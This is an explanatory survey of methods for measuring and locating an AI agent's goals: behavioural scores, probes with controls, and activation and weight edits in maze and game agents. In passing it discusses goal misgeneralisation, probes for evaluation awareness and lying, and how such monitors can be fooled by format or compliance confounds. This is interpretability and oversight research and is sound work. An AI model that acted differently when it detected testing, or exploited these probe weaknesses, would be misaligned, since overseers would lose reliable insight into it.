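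MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, score each candidate by how much better than chance it predicts the agent's actions. The candidate is a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number. Since the agent may be pursuing it imperfectly, they consider every level of success the agent could have, and for each level take the most random policy that achieves it. For a single choice, this policy gives each action a probability proportional to e^(βU), where U is the expected utility of the action and β measures competence. The score is

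MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(a)] − log(1/m),

where π_β(a) is the predicted probability of the action the agent took and m is the number of actions available. MEG stands for *maximum entropy goal-directedness*.

Suppose cheese is equally likely to be to the left or right of a mouse, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The utility is 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The best fit is β = ln 2, because 2/(2 + ½) = 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum. In bits, the two scores are 0.28 and 1, which in this example equal the amount of goal information each mouse uses to choose.

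The researchers tested the measure in CliffWorld, a windy grid with a goal square and a cliff. As the agents' actions became more random, the score fell towards zero. The score for the true reward also fell when the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, because reaching an easier target is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming for it. But the agents always went to the nearest goal squares, so a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted their behaviour better than the true reward did. The best-scoring candidate can therefore be narrower than the reward behind the agent's behaviour. Researchers could tell the two apart by blocking the nearest squares and seeing whether the agent goes to the others.

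The measure can't always distinguish a target from a step on the way to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect an outcome only through some intermediate event, its score for the event is at least as high as its score for the outcome. So a rat that can get food only by pressing a lever scores at least as high for the lever being pressed as for getting the food. Devaluing the food can show which of the two is the target.

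The scores also depend on which outcomes the researcher measures. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for a utility function that rewards the actions it takes, and a target may not show up if nobody measures it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), who deny that goal-directedness is objective, point out in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that it is unclear how finely to specify a goal. In a maze with one piece of cheese, "eat this cheese", "eat any cheese" and "stop being hungry" all predict the same turns.

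### Allowing for ability

A mouse that goes the right way only half the time scores zero. This may be because it doesn't want the cheese or because it can't smell it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests a language model in a grid world, likewise warns that consistent failure may reflect limited ability.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure ability first. Their score is

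GD = (R − R₀) / (R\* − R₀).

Here R is the agent's average result, R₀ is the average result of acting at random and R\* is the average result if the agent made full use of its abilities. In one task, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two simulated blocks. Suppose it picks the two from three blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. A random pair averages 15 centimetres and the tallest pair averages 16.25. Measurements are noisy, but the model can repeat them. If it can measure well enough to average 16 centimetres but its towers average only 15.6, its score is (15.6 − 15)/(16 − 15) = 0.6. If 15.6 were the best average its measuring ability allowed, the same towers would score 1.

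To estimate R\*, the researchers gave each model the parts of the task separately. For the tower, they asked it to find the height of a single block, recorded its errors, and simulated 10,000 attempts with errors of that size.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and built a poor tower anyway. In a task where a fifth of the models' actions went wrong at random, no model performed perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet still scored very highly because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. Newer models have replaced all eight, so the results are more useful for demonstrating the method than for judging current systems.

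The method assumes that a model uses its abilities more fully on a small task than on a large one. A low score could also come from a competing target that the model acquired in training, such as finishing quickly. Since the researchers state the goal in the prompt, the score measures how far a model pursues a known target and can't be used to identify an unknown one.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

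In the version of inverse reinforcement learning that MacDermott and colleagues adapted, the observer still has to supply the candidate targets, this time as a list of features such as reaching the cheese and reaching the corner. The algorithm looks for a policy that matches the agent on those features but is otherwise as random as possible. The weights it puts on the features are the inferred reward.

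Many rewards fit the same policy, for two reasons that Langosco and colleagues describe, drawing on earlier work by Amin and Singh. First, some rewards lead to the same actions everywhere. No experiment can distinguish a reward of 1 for the cheese from a reward of 10, but this hardly matters because the agent would act the same way under both. Second, some rewards lead to the same actions only in the situations that the observer has seen, as "reach the coin" and "move right" did during training. Observing the agent in new situations can show which of these rewards fits its behaviour.

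But new situations don't remove the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann identified, in which the same behaviour fits a different reward if we assume the agent plans differently. The odds of 59,049 to 1 in favour of the cheese depend on assuming that the agent follows its target at 90% of junctions. If it went against its target at 90% of junctions, the same five turns would favour the corner by the same odds. Similarly, MEG gives a mouse that always avoids the cheese the same score for it, 0.69, as a mouse that always goes to it. We usually assume that agents are trying to succeed, which is sensible for an agent trained to earn rewards, but the assumption doesn't come from the behaviour.

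### Predicting behaviour in new situations

An observer who knows an agent's target may still be unable to predict its next action without knowing its world model. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can learn from the behaviour of an AI that picks the best action according to its world model. They assume that the model correctly predicts the results of every action in the training environment.

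Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. During training, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. The results, as percentages of all patients, are:

| Treatment | In range, good result | In range, poor result | Out of range, good result | Out of range, poor result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 |

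B is the better choice, with good results for 60% of patients against 40% for A. Suppose the AI then has to treat patients who also take a drug that puts everyone's blood pressure in the range. The results are known for the 40% whose blood pressure would have been in the range anyway. For the other 60%, the training data don't show what either treatment would do. The AI may believe that B would help all of them and A none, which puts B ahead by 40 + 60 − 20 = 80 percentage points. Or it may believe that A would help all of them and B none, which puts B behind by 20 + 60 − 40 = 40 points. Although B did at least as well as A in both groups during training, the observer can't rule out either treatment.

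The prediction gets easier when the new situation resembles the old one. If 90% of patients had been in the range, with the same success rates there, B would have to be ahead by at least 90 − 45 − 10 = 35 points, and the observer could rule out A. Seeing the AI in more environments also tightens the limits. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, and not what the change is, no amount of data from the original environment can rule out any action.

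All of this assumes that the observer knows the AI's utility function. If the AI has instead learned a stand-in for that function, and the observer knows nothing about how the two are related, the AI's past behaviour puts no limit on its preferences in the new situation. Partial knowledge helps a little. For example, if the observer knows that the stand-in counts at least 90% of the good results as good, whichever treatment the patient had, then with the new drug the AI could rate B anywhere from 64 points worse than A to 82 points better.

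These limits apply to observers who have access only to an agent's behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering a network could reveal which outcomes it is directed towards, and that these findings could still hold in new situations. In 2024, however, they thought behavioural methods were more practical.

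## Finding target information in a network with probes

Behavioural tests can narrow the possible targets to a short list, such as the cheese and the corner. To look for these candidates inside the network, researchers usually train a *probe*, a small model that predicts a fact from the network's activations. If a probe can predict the cheese's position from one layer's activations, that layer contains information about the position. But almost any network that receives a picture of the maze contains this information, even if it is untrained, so a probe's score means little until researchers compare it with other scores.

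### The procedure

For a maze network, the steps are:

1. Choose a fact to decode, such as which column the cheese is in. The fact has to vary between mazes, so this method can find run-time target information but not the fixed part.
2. Generate mazes in which the cheese's position is independent of everything else that varies, including the positions of other objects and the mouse's best first step.
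3. Run the network on every maze and record each layer's activations.
4. Train a separate probe for each layer, using most of the mazes.
5. Test the probes on the remaining mazes, then on a new kind of maze, such as a larger one.
6. Repeat the process with controls, such as an untrained network.

The most common kind is a *linear probe*, which predicts w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Even a probe this simple can fit its training data perfectly when the activations contain no signal, if it has more inputs than training examples. The probes in *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so only their score on new examples could show whether the activations contained a signal.

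For a position, the score is usually R², which is 1 minus the probe's squared error divided by the squared error of always guessing the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does worse than always guessing the average scores below 0. For a yes-or-no question, the score is usually accuracy, which can mislead when one answer is rare. In a maze of 25 × 25 squares, a probe that always answers "no" to "is the cheese on this square?" is right 99.8% of the time. *Balanced accuracy* averages the success rates on the "yes" and "no" cases, so this probe scores 50%.

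### Probing the maze networks

*High-level interpretability* (Colognese and Jose, 2023) gave an early demonstration using three networks with the same architecture. Two came from Langosco and colleagues' work on goal misgeneralisation. One of these was trained with the cheese anywhere in a 15 × 15 region and usually goes to the cheese, and the other is the network that goes to the top right corner. The third network was untrained, with random weights.

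Each layer of these networks produces several grids of activations, called *channels*, that cover the whole maze image. The researchers used two kinds of linear probe. A *full-image probe* takes all the activations in one or more channels and predicts an object's coordinate. A *convolutional probe* takes the activations at one point of the grid and predicts whether the object is there. The convolutional probe works well if some channel becomes active wherever the cheese is, but it would miss a channel whose total activity means "go left". A full-image probe might detect such a channel.

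Colognese and Jose typically used images of 1,500 mazes. They predicted that the cheese's position would be easier to decode from the later layers of the cheese-seeking network than from the later layers of the other two networks, which don't need it to choose actions. They found this difference in both the middle and later layers.

They then added a red gem to the mazes. In the middle and later layers of the cheese-seeking network, probes could decode the positions of the cheese and the mouse, but they could decode the gem's position only about as well as in the random network. The gem was also harder than the cheese to decode from the input image, but that probably doesn't explain its low score, because the mouse was even harder to decode from the image and probes still found it easily in the later layers.

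The convolutional probes for the cheese scored above the 50% baseline in the random network. The network's layers all transform the same image, and *residual connections*, which add a layer's input to its output, carry the image forward to later layers.

The researchers acknowledge that their experiments were exploratory. They had only one network of each kind, so chance differences between training runs could explain part of the result. They could not locate the action-selection mechanism and assumed that it was in the middle or later layers. Their method also could not distinguish a network that goes to the cheese from one that avoids it, because both need information about the cheese's location.

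The method also failed to find the corner-seeking network's target. Probes found the location of the top right corner in all the models, which is unsurprising because the corner is visible in every image. The corner-seeking network may not need to compute a location at all. A general tendency to go up and to the right, fixed in its weights, might be enough, in which case there would be no run-time target information for a probe to find.

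### What a probe score means

Colognese and Jose originally treated probe scores as a stand-in for the mutual information between the activations and the cheese's position. A reader called Nora pointed out that this was wrong because of the *data processing inequality*, which states that no calculation on data can increase its mutual information with anything else. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any of 16 squares, the input image carries log₂ 16 = 4 bits about the cheese's position. No layer can carry more, so a search for the part of the network with the most information about the cheese could never do better than the input image. Colognese and Jose added the correction to their essay.

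Nora's alternative was that probes measure a kind of *usable* information. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define it relative to a set V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Let H_V(Y|X) be the lowest average value of −log₂ p that any predictor in V can achieve, where p is the probability it gives to the true value of Y after seeing X. Let H_V(Y) be the lowest average for predictors that don't see X. The usable information is then

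I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X).

If V contains every possible predictor, this is Shannon's mutual information. With a smaller V, it can be much less. Suppose a layer has two activations, a and b, and these four cases are equally common:

| a | b | Side the cheese is on | \|a − b\| |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | left | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | right | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | right | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | left | 0 |

Together, a and b determine the side, so they carry 1 bit about it. No weighted sum of a and b separates left from right. The best linear probe gives each side a probability of one half, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. If the next layer computes |a − b|, which takes two ReLU units, a linear probe on that layer can recover the whole bit. This computation puts the information about the cheese in a form that the probe can use, without adding any.

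Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. To someone with unlimited computing power, the encrypted message is as informative as the plain text, but anyone else can use only the plain text. They also prove that for linear predictors with a fixed, normally distributed error, usable information is proportional to R². A full-image probe's score therefore estimates how much information about the position is linearly usable.

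The maze experiments therefore show only that a linear probe could use the cheese's position more easily in the later layers of the cheese-seeking network than in those of the other two networks. The other two may have carried just as much information about it in a less convenient form. Likewise, the low score for the gem doesn't mean that the network had discarded the gem's position.

Linear usability is still worth measuring because a unit in the next layer, like a linear probe, computes a weighted sum of activations plus a constant. A single unit could therefore, in principle, decode whatever a linear probe can decode from the layer.

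### What each control rules out

*Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the consensus on probes as being that accuracy means something only relative to a declared control. The main controls rule out different explanations of a high score:

| Control | Explanation it rules out if the control scores much lower |
|---|---|
| The same kind of probe on the raw input | The fact was already easy to decode from the input |
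| An untrained network | The architecture makes the fact decodable without any training |
| A network trained on another target | Any training in these mazes makes the fact decodable |
| A non-target object in the same network | The network makes the position of every object decodable |
| Shuffled labels | The fitting procedure produces high scores by chance |
| Arbitrary labels | The probe succeeds by memorising the answers |

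If a simpler probe scores about as high as a flexible one, the flexible probe's extra capacity doesn't explain its success. If the simpler probe scores much lower, the flexible one may be computing the answer itself, or the network may encode the information in a form that the simpler probe can't read.

A probe on an untrained network is often a much harder control to beat than guessing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes probes trained on each layer of the language model BERT to predict whether a film review is positive. The probes on every layer did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes trained on 100 versions of BERT with different random weights.

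To calculate significance, they count how many of B random networks score at least as high as the trained one. If k do, the p-value is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so 20 are just enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Some findings pass this test. In another experiment, the researchers decoded the latitude and longitude of places from their names in the language model Pythia-160m. Much of this information was available before the first layer, where R² was about 0.45. In a network with random layers, R² fell to about 0.38 by the final layer, and the trained network's final layers scored significantly higher than the random ones. We can credit to training only the amount by which a score exceeds the random network's score.

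Shuffling the labels gives each maze the cheese position from another maze. This breaks any connection between activations and labels, so any remaining success comes from the fitting procedure. *From Behavior to Mechanism* repeated its whole procedure 200 times for each layer with shuffled labels, and required the real accuracy to exceed the resulting range of scores. But shuffling also breaks the connection between the labels and anything correlated with the cheese's position, so a probe that had learned to detect the mouse's next step instead of the cheese could easily pass this test.

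### When the probe does the work

A flexible enough probe can work out an answer that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with arbitrary labels. They trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word from the activations of the language model ELMo. For comparison, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the real accuracy minus the accuracy on random labels:

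| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large probe gained only 0.1 points on the real task, and its high accuracy on random labels shows that it could have memorised most of what it needed. Measuring selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

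For a maze network, we could colour each square red or blue at random and train a probe to predict the colour of the square the cheese is on. Computing these colours would not help the network solve the maze. If the probe still learns to predict them, it is flexible enough to turn the cheese's position into almost any other fact. Its success with another fact would then be weak evidence that the network computes that fact.

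Researchers disagree about how flexible a probe should be. According to *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), some favour minimal probes, so that any success is due to the activations, while others favour the most expressive probe available, because a weak one underestimates how much information is present. In a fully visible maze, finding the cheese's position with an expressive probe is of little interest, since we already know that the position is in the input. But a linear probe can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* gives this as the reason for its linear probes' poor results. It therefore makes sense to try both and report the random-label score for each.

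### When the label matches something else

A probe learns whatever predicts its labels. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, demonstrated this with an image-recognition network and 148 kinds of object. They trained ordinary probes, for example to detect horses. They then collected images without horses that the probe had mistaken for horses, and trained a second probe to detect those images. The second probes had seen no examples of their objects, yet they identified them with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes' weights also pointed in similar directions, so the ordinary probes probably relied heavily on things that tend to appear with the object.

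Testing on new examples of the same kind doesn't reveal this problem. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, examined probes that are supposed to detect whether a language model is being tested or used. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which also differ in format. Devbunova varied purpose and format separately. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as tests:

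| Prompt | Probe trained on the usual two kinds | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, casual format | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary use, casual format | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary use, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. The other probe did much better, but its training and test prompts came from the same few collections, so it may have learned to recognise those collections. Neither probe classified any prompt from two sets of safety tests as a test.

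*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) similarly found evidence that some earlier probes for truth were tracking whether the model was complying with its instructions. A new probe, trained on examples that separated truth from compliance, distinguished truths from lies perfectly on all three test sets designed to expose such confusions. But passing tests for known confusions doesn't rule out others. On Gemma 4, one earlier probe was also nearly perfect on all three sets, yet in another condition it ranked a truth and a lie in the right order only 17% of the time.

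Target information is most likely to be confused with information about the next action. Suppose the mouse's best first step is towards the cheese's side of the maze in 90% of mazes. A probe that has learned only to detect the planned step will get the cheese's side right 90% of the time, including in new mazes. The probe will be wrong in the other 10%, where the mouse has to start with a detour. Researchers should therefore separately report the probe's accuracy on mazes that start with a detour.

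Neuroscientists use detours for the same purpose. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee et al., 2026) used recordings from monkeys' brains to select the object that a simulated robot arm should grasp. When the monkeys reached straight for a target, it could be decoded about as accurately from the primary motor cortex (81%), which mostly reflects the current movement, as from the premotor cortex (83%), which is more involved in planning. But in mazes where the hand's first movement did not match the final target, the arm completed 77% of its grasps with premotor signals and only 53% with primary motor signals.

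*Act with Intent* (2026) compares pairs of cases where a robot pursues the same objective through different movements with pairs where it pursues different objectives through similar movements. Activations that represent the target should be more alike within the first kind of pair. This comparison would also work for maze networks.

### Mistaking world knowledge for a goal

Probes could decode the mouse's position, as well as the cheese's, from the later layers of the cheese-seeking network, but the mouse's position isn't the network's target. The network needs it, along with the positions of the walls, to choose a route. A probe could therefore score high and pass every test against untrained networks and shuffled labels while decoding other information about the world instead of the target.

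The most useful control is a network trained on another target. Both networks need information about where the mouse and the walls are, so these positions should be about equally decodable in each, while the cheese's position should be easier to decode in the network trained to reach it. If some mazes contained a cat, its position would also be easier to decode in a network trained to avoid it, so this comparison can't distinguish a target from a danger. Watching whether the mouse approaches or runs away would distinguish them.

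A layer may also contain information that nothing later in the network uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the paper that gives this example, recommends using probes to generate hypotheses and other methods to test them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports cases in which what a probe detects differs from what drives a model's behaviour. To find out whether the network's information about the cheese affects where the mouse goes, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the mouse goes somewhere else.

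## Testing whether target information drives the agent's actions

A probe can decode the cheese's position from a layer even if nothing later in the network uses it. Suppose a layer has two activations, x and y, and y is the column that contains the cheese. If every weight from y to the next layer is zero, a probe can still read the column perfectly, but changing y doesn't affect the agent's actions. In general, adding v to the activations h doesn't change the output of a next layer with weights W if Wv = 0, because then W(h + v) = Wh.

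*Decodability is Not Causality* tests the language model Gemma 2 when it has been told to answer factual questions falsely. The researchers split the model's activations into 16,384 features, then ranked the features by how much a truth probe relied on each one and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing features that ranked highly in both changed 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. The comparison is partly circular, because the researchers had picked the shared features for their influence on the answer. The gap was smaller on statements they hadn't used for the ranking, where the figures were 12%, 8.5% and 1%.

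### Four kinds of edit

The simplest way to test whether a network uses some information is to remove it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this using the weights w of a linear probe, subtracting (w·h / w·w)w from the activations h so that w·h becomes zero. For example, with w = (3, 4) and h = (2, 1), subtracting (1.2, 1.6) gives (0.8, −0.6), and w·h falls from 10 to 0. Another probe might still find the information in a different direction, so the method trains a new probe and repeats the subtraction.

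According to Barez and colleagues, removal tests whether information matters to the behaviour, while swapping in activations from another run tests whether it is enough to produce the behaviour. Researchers can also write in a new target by hand or copy weights from another agent. Each edit needs its own control:

| Edit | Expected result if the edited part holds the target | Control |
|---|---|---|
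| Remove the target information | The agent stops heading for the target but can still get around | Remove the same amount of random information |
| Swap in activations from a run with another target | The agent heads for the other run's target | Swap from a run with the same target but different surroundings |
| Write in a new target by hand | The agent heads for the new target, whatever route that takes | Make an equally large edit in a random direction |
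| Copy weights from an agent with another target | The agent pursues the other agent's target and keeps its skills | Copy the same number of other weights |

For experiments that remove information, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) adds a check that putting the information back restores the original performance.

The small thermostat network shows why a swap needs its control. Suppose the set point comes from a dial. In a room at 18 degrees, the two hidden units are (2, 0) with the dial at 20 and (0, 2) with the dial at 16. Copying (2, 0) into the run with the dial at 16 turns the radiator on, as we'd expect if the hidden units held the set point. But a room at 14 degrees with the dial at 16 also gives (2, 0). Copying from that run turns the radiator on too, even though the dial is at 16 in both runs, because the hidden units hold the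 difference between the set point and the temperature.

### Two goals in one maze network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) ran several of these tests on one of Langosco and colleagues' maze networks, which steers a mouse. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 region at the top right. When the cheese can be anywhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

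The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the corner. A logistic regression using three distances correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time, making 38% fewer errors than always predicting "cheese". The mouse was more likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was close to the corner and close to the decision square, with the latter distance measured both in steps and in a straight line.

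Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has more than one goal, and that the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues. The remaining errors could come from features they didn't measure or from chance, since the mouse samples its actions from the network's probabilities. The distance from the cheese to the corner was the most useful predictor. Leaving it out lowered accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the other distances lowered it by less than one percentage point. The straight-line distance is a surprising predictor, because the number of steps should matter more to an agent whose only goal is to reach the cheese quickly. But the two are strongly correlated, and Mini and colleagues are cautious about whether the straight-line distance has an effect of its own.

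### Swapping the cheese's location

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. The researchers looked at pictures of the grids and found 11 channels with positive activations where the cheese was. One channel would be enough to record the location, so this information is redundant, and changing one copy may not fully change the target.

They then replaced these 11 channels with the same channels from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most likely action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

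If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the 11% figure should have been zero. Either they carry something else about the maze, or mixing activations from two mazes disturbs the network. The 40% figure would be below 100% even if the channels held all the network's information about the cheese, because the mouse often has to make the same turn to reach the new location and sometimes ignores the cheese. The 40% figure also counts any change of action, including turns away from the new location.

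As a control, the researchers swapped 11 other channels, chosen at random. This time they measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes:

| Channels swapped | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The location of the cheese in the other maze made a clear difference only for the cheese-tracking channels. Even for those, a swap that kept the cheese in the same place had 70% as much effect as one that moved it. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that this difference is smaller than they would expect if the channels depended only on the cheese's location.

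### Writing in a new location

The researchers also set a single activation in one of these channels, channel 55, to +5.5. The mouse then often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, even though only one of the layer's 32,768 activations had changed. The edit shows whether the mouse approaches or avoids whatever the channel marks, which probes can't show.

To measure how well this works, Mini and colleagues took the shortest path to the edited square and calculated

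(π₁ × π₂ × … × π_t)^(1/t),

where π₁ is the probability of the correct action at the first step, π₂ at the second, and so on for t steps. The average over all squares of 13 × 13 mazes was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

These are typical probabilities for one step, not success rates. A mouse with a 0.647 chance of taking each step correctly would complete a ten-step path without a mistake 1.3% of the time, compared with 2.6% for a mouse with a 0.695 chance, so editing the other ten channels as well helps more than the small rise in the score suggests. The mouse can also arrive after a pause or a wrong turn, which the score doesn't count.

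Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that other parts of the network also track the cheese, but the edits may also have worked less well because they poorly imitate how real cheese changes the activations. Both edits also worked less well for squares far from the path to the top right corner.

In another test, the researchers recorded the layer's activations at the start of a maze, with and without the cheese, and subtracted the difference from the activations at every step. The mouse became much less likely to turn towards the cheese. Adding the difference did nothing, though it should have had the opposite effect if the difference measured how strongly the network pursues cheese. A difference taken from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same place. Subtracting it often had the same effect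 as hiding the cheese. These edits therefore seem to change the run-time information about where the cheese is, but not the fixed information that cheese is something to approach.

### Changing what the network computes from

An edit can produce the expected action without changing the agent's target. Suppose the agent is at a junction and the new target is to the right. An edit that changes where the agent represents the cheese would have the same effect as one that only makes it turn right. Changing the walls so that the route to the new target starts with a left turn would distinguish the two. An agent that uses the edited cheese location to plan its route would turn left, while an agent that the edit only makes turn right would still turn right.

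*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports a test of this kind on language models. Shih, Winnicki and Darve trained a model on a puzzle in which every move changes a state, and the model writes down the state after each move. One part of the state is a bit, 0 or 1, that depends on the order of the moves. They edited the activations at the written bit to represent the opposite value, without changing the text. If the model computes from the edited value, its next answer should be the result of applying the next move to that value.

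This happened 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under another, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same rank. When the researchers kept the edit and changed the next move, the answer changed to match. They also pasted in activations from a real run whose next bit conflicted with the correct one. The model followed the current move 80% of the time under one set of rules and 90% under the other, rather than copying the other run's result.

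A probe could also decode the written bit perfectly in two comparison models, one with no training on the puzzle and one trained to give only the final answer. The same edit did not redirect either model, which shows that a probe can read information that a model doesn't use in the way the task requires.

Shih and colleagues then examined *activation steering*, which adds a vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. One vector made Llama 3.1 translate words into Spanish, and another made Qwen2.5 put verbs into the past tense, even though the examples in the prompt were scrambled. For comparison, the researchers replaced the activations at every remaining layer with those from a prompt with correct examples. As a share of that effect, other edits achieved:

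| Edit at one layer | Llama, Spanish | Qwen, past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at full strength | 82% | 54% |
| Steering vector at the size of the natural change | 1.7% | 0.7% |
| Activations from the correct prompt | −1.5% | 1.4% |

At full strength, the vectors were 26 and 77 times as large as the change correct examples normally cause. The steering therefore worked without recreating the activations the model has when it does the task naturally. In Qwen, a vector made for a different task worked at least as well. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so they can't say how common this is.

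The maze edit looks more like a change to the information the network uses to choose its moves. Paths to different squares need different turns, so a constant push in one direction couldn't produce high scores for all of them. But Mini and colleagues chose +5.5 by trying different values, so the edit may still produce activations that never occur naturally.

Even swapping activations between two natural runs can produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Suppose the natural values of two activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first activation from a run with (1, 0) and the second from a run with (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that three common editing methods shift activations away from their natural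 values. These shifts are harmless if later layers ignore them, but they can also activate parts of the network that are normally inactive, which may produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason.

### When an edit does nothing

A failed edit is also hard to interpret. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that reasons in text before each move in a grid world. A probe could estimate how settled the model was on a move from its activations at the last 12 tokens (short pieces of text) of its reasoning so far. Adding a vector for a chosen move at those tokens produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector, but replacing all the activations there with those from another decision produced the other decision's move in 20.8% of cases.

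Editing the text worked much better. Adding a sentence that said the model's second choice was correct always changed its preferred move when its eventual move had a probability below 0.7. At probabilities of 0.95 or above, the added sentence changed the preferred move in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence did so in only 9.6% of cases.

Okcu and colleagues warn that the failed edits don't prove the model wasn't using the information. It might have used other copies, such as those at earlier tokens. The probe also measured how settled the choice was, not which move the model had chosen, so the place where the probe worked best may not have been the best place to change the move. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* similarly reports that single-layer swaps in GPT-OSS-20B never changed its move, though swapping every layer did.

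### Moving weights between agents

Fixed target information is in the weights, so researchers can also test it by copying weights between agents. They tried this on a small agent for Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game based on Minecraft, after activation edits failed.

The first experiment used linear probes on the agent's activations to predict which of several possible goals it was pursuing. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation, because the agent's surroundings and the items it carries often make the next sensible task obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the activations did not make the agent pursue other goals.

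Next, the researchers further trained copies of the agent on different rewards, such as one for killing cows, and copied some of the resulting weights into the original agent. Replacing 0.01% to 1% of its 5 million weights was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new task.

So an agent's target can be easy to change through its weights even when linear probes of its activations do no better than the baseline. As *Before the Choice* (2026) points out, a deterministic network's complete input determines its activations, so the Craftax result means only that these goals were no easier to read from the activations than from the observation. For instance, an agent might have a reflex to attack any cow it sees. Its weights would then favour killing cows even if no activation represented "kill cows" as the current goal.

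The transplants don't show that the original target was stored in the weights the researchers replaced. In the lookup-table thermostat, changing 4 of the 41 rows moves the set point from 20 to 16 degrees, although no row contains the set point. The Craftax agent also seemed to have separate weights for each goal, rather than a shared set that could be aimed at any goal. The researchers interpreted these separate weights as reflexes rather than long-term planning. Such transplants can retarget an agent only after someone has trained a copy to pursue the new target.

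### Retargeting a search

Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposed a much more flexible way to retarget an AI. Wentworth assumes that the AI has learned a concept of what we want it to pursue, such as what its user intends, and that it has a general-purpose search process that can look for ways to achieve any target it is given. Researchers would find both, then set the concept as the target of the search.

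If people could set the agent's target directly, they wouldn't have to rely on training to produce it, which would prevent goal misgeneralisation. They would still have to choose a safe target. Wentworth doesn't think the method is reliable enough to try on a superintelligent AI, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

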